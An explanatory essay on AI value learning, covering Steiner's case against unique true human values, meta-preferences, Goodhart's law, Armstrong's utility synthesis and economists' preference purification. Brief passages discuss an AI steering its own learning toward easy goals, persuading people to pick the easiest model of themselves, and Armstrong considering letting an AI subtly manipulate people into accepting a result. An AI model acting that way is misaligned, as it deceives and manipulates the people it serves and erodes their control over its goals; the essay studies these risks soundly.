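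Steiner concludes that people have no single set of true values for an AI to find. To infer a person's preferences from a physical system, an observer has to decide which atoms belong to the person, how to describe their surroundings, what to do when they contradict themselves, and how to extend what they want to new situations. Steiner thinks there is no uniquely correct way to make these decisions, so even someone who knew the exact state of his brain could reach several conclusions about what he wants. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he argues that the models behind these conclusions can all be acceptable, and that we shouldn't treat them as rival guesses about a hidden truth. The choice among these models should depend on how people want an AI to model them.

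### Meta-preferences

A wish about how an AI should model you is one kind of meta-preference. Others concern which of your desires you endorse and how to settle conflicts between them. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, gives the example of a smoker with a meta-preference against smoking. An AI could describe this smoker as someone who wants cigarettes and disapproves of wanting them, or as someone who wants to stop but has an addiction. Both descriptions may predict exactly the same smoking behavior, but an AI using the first might add cigarettes to the weekly shopping, while an AI using the second would leave them out. In Steiner's view, the smoker's preference for the second description would be a good enough reason to use it.

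Meta-preferences also affect how far an AI should take a single preference. Steiner likes both sugar and dancing, but he finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay home and eat sugar all day. We could describe this judgment as a rule for balancing two preferences, or as a single preference in a more detailed model of his life.

Many meta-preferences are conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* mentions wanting to adopt a philosophical position if someone presents a very convincing argument for it, and wanting to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disasters. The first is risky for an AI to act on, because a clever speaker can make many incompatible positions sound convincing.

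Some meta-preferences will be foolish, and an AI has to infer them from words and actions, like any other preferences. A zealot might want the AI to ignore every doubt they express. The AI could give more weight to the zealot's ordinary preferences, but the zealot would object to being modelled that way, so the decision would rest on somebody else's judgement. In practice, a language model can easily describe how someone wants to be modelled, but Steiner finds it hard to see how it would use that description to change the way it actually models them.

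### Comparing one model with others

According to Goodhart's law, optimising a measure tends to make it a worse indicator of what it used to indicate. If schools raise scores on a 100-question test by teaching only those 100 questions, the scores no longer show how much the pupils know. People who apply the law to AI usually imagine that a person has true values V and that the AI has learned an approximation U. However close U is to V in everyday life, an AI that maximises U may create strange situations in which the two differ greatly. On this view, any AI that learns values seems bound to fail, because its U will never equal V exactly.

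Steiner keeps the argument but replaces V. He treats U as one reasonable model of a person and compares it with others, especially those that people find obvious when they talk about what they want. In his version, optimisation is dangerous when it leads to situations where the models disagree.

For simple tasks, it doesn't matter whether there is one correct way to model a person. If a trainer rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring in, the dolphins may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Every reasonable model of the trainer includes a desire for a clean pool, so it does no harm to call that the trainer's true value. But reasonable models of the same person may differ on questions such as what to do with the galaxy. Nobody can comprehend the whole galaxy, so people apply preferences that they formed about smaller things.

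Steiner's version has the advantage that we can carry out the comparison, because we can calculate the best action under each of several models, whereas nobody can look up V. The difficulty is deciding which models are reasonable and whether there are enough of them. If every model omits someone's wish for privacy, a camera in every room will count as harmless under all of them, and their agreement won't show that it is.

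### Ten models of a dinner

Unlike with the ideal gas law, we don't know the conditions under which a preference is valid. Steiner suggests building many models that use variations of the same preference, and trusting the preference where the models roughly agree, a range he calls its domain of validity. The models have to agree about what the person prefers, because two models can predict the same behaviour and still differ completely on which outcome the person would be glad of.

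In his example, an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food and looks for the best possible meal. Nine of them rate one meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The table compares this meal with three others, whose ratings are invented. The last column shows the average rating minus the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings differ.

| Meal | Ratings | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
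|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange meal | nine 2s, one 1,000 | 101.8 | 2 | −197.6 |
| Pizza | ten 8s | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Curry | nine 9s, one 1 | 8.2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Feast | nine 9s, one 1,000 | 108.1 | 9 | −189.2 |

Averaging puts the strange meal far above the pizza, because one model's very high rating outweighs the other nine ratings. Steiner would rather give more weight to the pessimistic ratings, or subtract something for disagreement. Either rule puts the pizza above the strange meal, but each has a fault. Going by the lowest rating can put the curry below even the strange meal because of a single low rating. Subtracting the standard deviation excludes the feast, which every model rates above the pizza, merely because one model rates it higher still.

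Steiner accepts that averaging would be right if one of the ten models were true and we didn't know which. A one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000 would then be well worth taking. He recommends caution because he thinks there is no true model. But people who believe in true values have a reason for caution too. An AI that searches through thousands of meals for the highest rating will tend to find ones that some model overrates, so a rating of 1,000 on a ten-point scale is a good reason to distrust the model that produced it. If the AI distrusts the tenth model enough to give it a probability below 0.6%, the pizza has a higher average rating than the strange meal.

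### Unfamiliar situations

Steiner considers the wish to stay within the domain of validity a crucial meta-preference. He expects the whole idea of human preferences to break down in the strange situations where models of us disagree, and he doesn't believe that a wonderful world lies hidden there.

A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. Steiner had said that he wouldn't trust his own judgements of situations chosen to make them strange, and that a trustworthy AI would look at such situations and then avoid them. This is a good reason not to let an AI search for extremes, but it doesn't help much when every option is unfamiliar.

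Armstrong puts more emphasis on extending our concepts to cover new situations. In an interview with Filan, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares this to how the concept of energy changed when relativity replaced earlier physics. The new concept isn't identical to the old one, but it is clearly continuous with it. Similarly, someone may prefer "natural" products in a future where the word hardly applies to anything. Armstrong suggests that an AI could then use the qualities people associate with the word, such as being healthy, traditional and non-polluting. But a new product might be healthy and non-polluting without being traditional, and the AI would have to decide which quality mattered most.

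### Are true values only hard to find?

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, objected that Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer. An observer may struggle to decide where a person ends or what to make of their contradictions, but that doesn't prove there are no good values to find. Shimi also asked what Steiner was denying. The claim that no combination of beliefs and desires predicts anyone perfectly is uncontroversial and rather boring, and Shimi found no argument for the bolder claim that no combination comes close enough.

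Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the habit of assuming that people have a utility function and judging an AI by it, and agreed that he needed to be clearer. Shimi's objection is correct, but Steiner doesn't need the bolder claim. That claim would even undermine his position, which relies on agent-shaped models that predict people well. He only needs several models to predict a person about equally well but differ on what the person wants. This is likely because an observer has to make many choices, though that doesn't prove it.

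Shimi also noted that the usual warning from Goodhart's law doesn't require true values to exist. Someone who wants to prove that a task is impossible can assume the most favourable conditions. If an AI would go wrong even when people have definite values, it would presumably do no better when they don't. Steiner is more hopeful, because he thinks the AI only has to end up somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that we could reasonably attribute to people. This makes the task easier only if every part of the blob is acceptable.

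Steve Byrnes, who works on how the brain produces human motivation, suggested that conflicts between models are conflicts between preferences. In the trolley problem, a person can save several lives by diverting a runaway tram towards someone else. Byrnes would say that his preference for saving lives conflicts here with his preference against killing people. He finds it slightly weird to say that different models of him conflict.

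Steiner was happy with this rewording, but he doesn't think the preferences usually behave like small agents bargaining inside a person. He isn't going to, for example, push the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. People who talk about inner agents tend to imagine a couple of dozen separate ones, whereas Steiner imagines something like ten thousand overlapping models.

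Two models of a person can conflict even when the person feels no conflict. Suppose someone has drunk hot tea every evening for years. One model of them contains a preference for tea, and another a preference for hot drinks. The models imply different answers about whether to offer this person iced tea or hot chocolate. The person has never thought about it, and their brain may not contain an answer yet. Byrnes's way of talking works better for the trolley problem, where the person feels torn. In such cases, knowledge of how the brain produces motivation might also help us reject some of the models.

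### Learning how people want to be modelled

To learn how people want to be modeled, an AI has to interpret what they say and do, which already requires a model of them. Steiner agrees that this is self-referential but finds it acceptable, because an AI has to start somewhere. He regards even the decision to learn from humans rather than from evolution as a kind of meta-preference. He admits the starting point affects where the AI ends up, and says we might want to understand this process better and make sure it leads somewhere sensible.

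An invented example shows when the starting point matters. Suppose an AI gives weight w to what people say and 1 − w to what they do. Going by what people say, w should be 0.9, and going by what they do, it should be 0.2. If the AI mixes these two answers according to its current weights, the new weight is

$$w' = 0.9w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.7w$$

An AI that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.83 and then 0.78. One that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.27 and then 0.39. Both approach two thirds, because each correction is 70% as large as the last. If the AI instead follows whichever source has more weight, one that starts at 0.9 never moves, and one that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.2 and stays there.

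So the circularity is sometimes harmless. But even the AI that mixes the answers must infer the figures of 0.9 and 0.2 from words and actions, and a different way of interpreting people might give different figures.

A more serious worry is that the AI might influence the answer. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argues that an AI whose goal depends on what it learns will try to steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Christiano and Jessica Taylor disagreed in the comments, because in ordinary Bayesian IRL the person's values are a fact that predates the AI's actions, so the AI gains nothing by changing what the person says. Taylor imagined an AI that thinks there is a 40% chance that someone likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to them if they like it and −5 if they don't, so its expected value is −1. The AI therefore doesn't give it to them,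 even if taking it would make them say they liked it.

Steiner can't rely on this protection in the same way, since he denies that there are true values for the AI to learn. An AI that let people choose how it modelled them might persuade them to choose whichever model was easiest to satisfy. Its designers could reduce this incentive by having the AI use only evidence of what people wanted before a set date. The AI's answer would still depend on how it interpreted that evidence, but it could no longer change the evidence.

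### One utility function for each person

Armstrong agrees with Steiner that human preferences are incomplete and contradictory, and that an AI would have to construct an answer. But he wants that answer to be a single utility function for each person. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inference, and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining preferences.

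The plan starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Armstrong locates these in people's mental models of the world, and acknowledges that doing so is a normative assumption. The AI finds the preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that avoid putting the person in an unusual state of mind. It then estimates the strength of each preference, groups similar ones, extends them to other situations and adds them up. Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights in this sum. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences.

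Suppose someone's liking for coffee has a weight of 3, their liking for a good night's sleep has a weight of 2.5, and they can't have both. Coffee scores higher. If they also wish they cared more about sleep, and the AI responds by raising the weight on sleep by half, to 3.75, then sleep scores higher.

Adding up preferences raises the same problem as averaging the ten models of a dinner, so Armstrong's plan first puts the preferences on a common scale. If each model's favourite meal counts as 10, and the other nine models already use the full scale, the strange meal averages only 2.8. The pizza gets almost nothing from the tenth model but still averages 7.2. Rescaling solves the problem here, but there are many ways to do it, and Steiner lists comparisons between models among the unsolved problems.

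Armstrong prefers a utility function because he expects it to stay the same when an agent can modify itself, while other kinds of preferences would drift. He also expects that if an AI told people "this is what you really prefer", they would probably answer "no!" just because a machine had said it. He suggests involving people in constructing the utility function, and even considers letting the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting a result that seemed safe. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and want to rebel even more.

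### The inner rational agent

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices are inconsistent. They often work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, and count that as what they want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this method preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. Many human models in IRL have the same structure. For example, the temptation model of the doughnut buyer removes the extra appeal of nearby things and treats what remains as the person's preference.

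In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and were asked what price they would sell it back for. Their median valuation was $7.12. Other students chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

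Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no mistake by picking whichever is at the front. Joe would then have no hidden preference for cake or fruit that correcting his errors could reveal.

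The same problem affects attempts to correct people's choices with a formula. Many people would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow both preferences. Some economists fit a model in which people distort the probabilities, then remove the distortion to recover what they "really" prefer. But these people have just read the correct probabilities and would repeat them if asked, so the fact that they choose as if they had misjudged the chances is weak evidence that they did.

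Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy supply. The coffee lover who picks up the wrong tin when half asleep is probably a similar case. Their criticism is strongest when there is no independent standard for what counts as a mistake, as with the mug and the cake.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification, questioned the criticisms made by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes a way to keep purification without an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes are consistent with one another. If purification only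 makes a person's preferences consistent, it needn't assume that any part of the person reasons perfectly. This version is more psychologically plausible, but a consistent person could value the mug at either price.

Infante and colleagues don't object to regularisation, their term for tidying up preferences to fit a model. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to turn the patient's inconsistent survey answers into a consistent set of preferences. The doctor can do this without believing that the patient had those preferences all along, just as an economist can assign one home address to someone who has two. Steiner's proposal is similar, except that he would also consult the patient's views about how to tidy up the answers.

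### Preferences as the target

A more radical option is to stop treating preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A reward function records the resulting preferences but not the reasons behind them. It also assumes that people can rank all their options. Someone choosing between a kind lie and a painful truth may care about both kindness and honesty without having a way to weigh one against the other.

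One suggested alternative is to represent the worth of an option as a range. Suppose the lie is worth between 4 and 8 to this person, and the truth between 5 and 7. The ranges overlap, so the person prefers neither. If the lie becomes slightly kinder and its range rises to between 4.5 and 8.5, the person still prefers neither. Single numbers can't represent this, because if two options have the same number, even a tiny improvement to one makes it the better choice.

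Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to compare everything on a single scale. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose that everyone with a stake negotiate standards appropriate to the assistant's role. That role might include warning users about a bad decision and then respecting their choice. These standards would be more stable than the user's preferences, which vary with time and situation. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and adds that current methods of training language models treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when they aim to include different points of view.

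Such standards would reduce how much an AI has to infer about each person, but the AI would still need a human model to apply them. Suppose people agreed that an assistant should help a smoker quit only if the smoker wants to. The assistant would still have to decide whether someone who buys cigarettes every day but says they want to quit really wants to.
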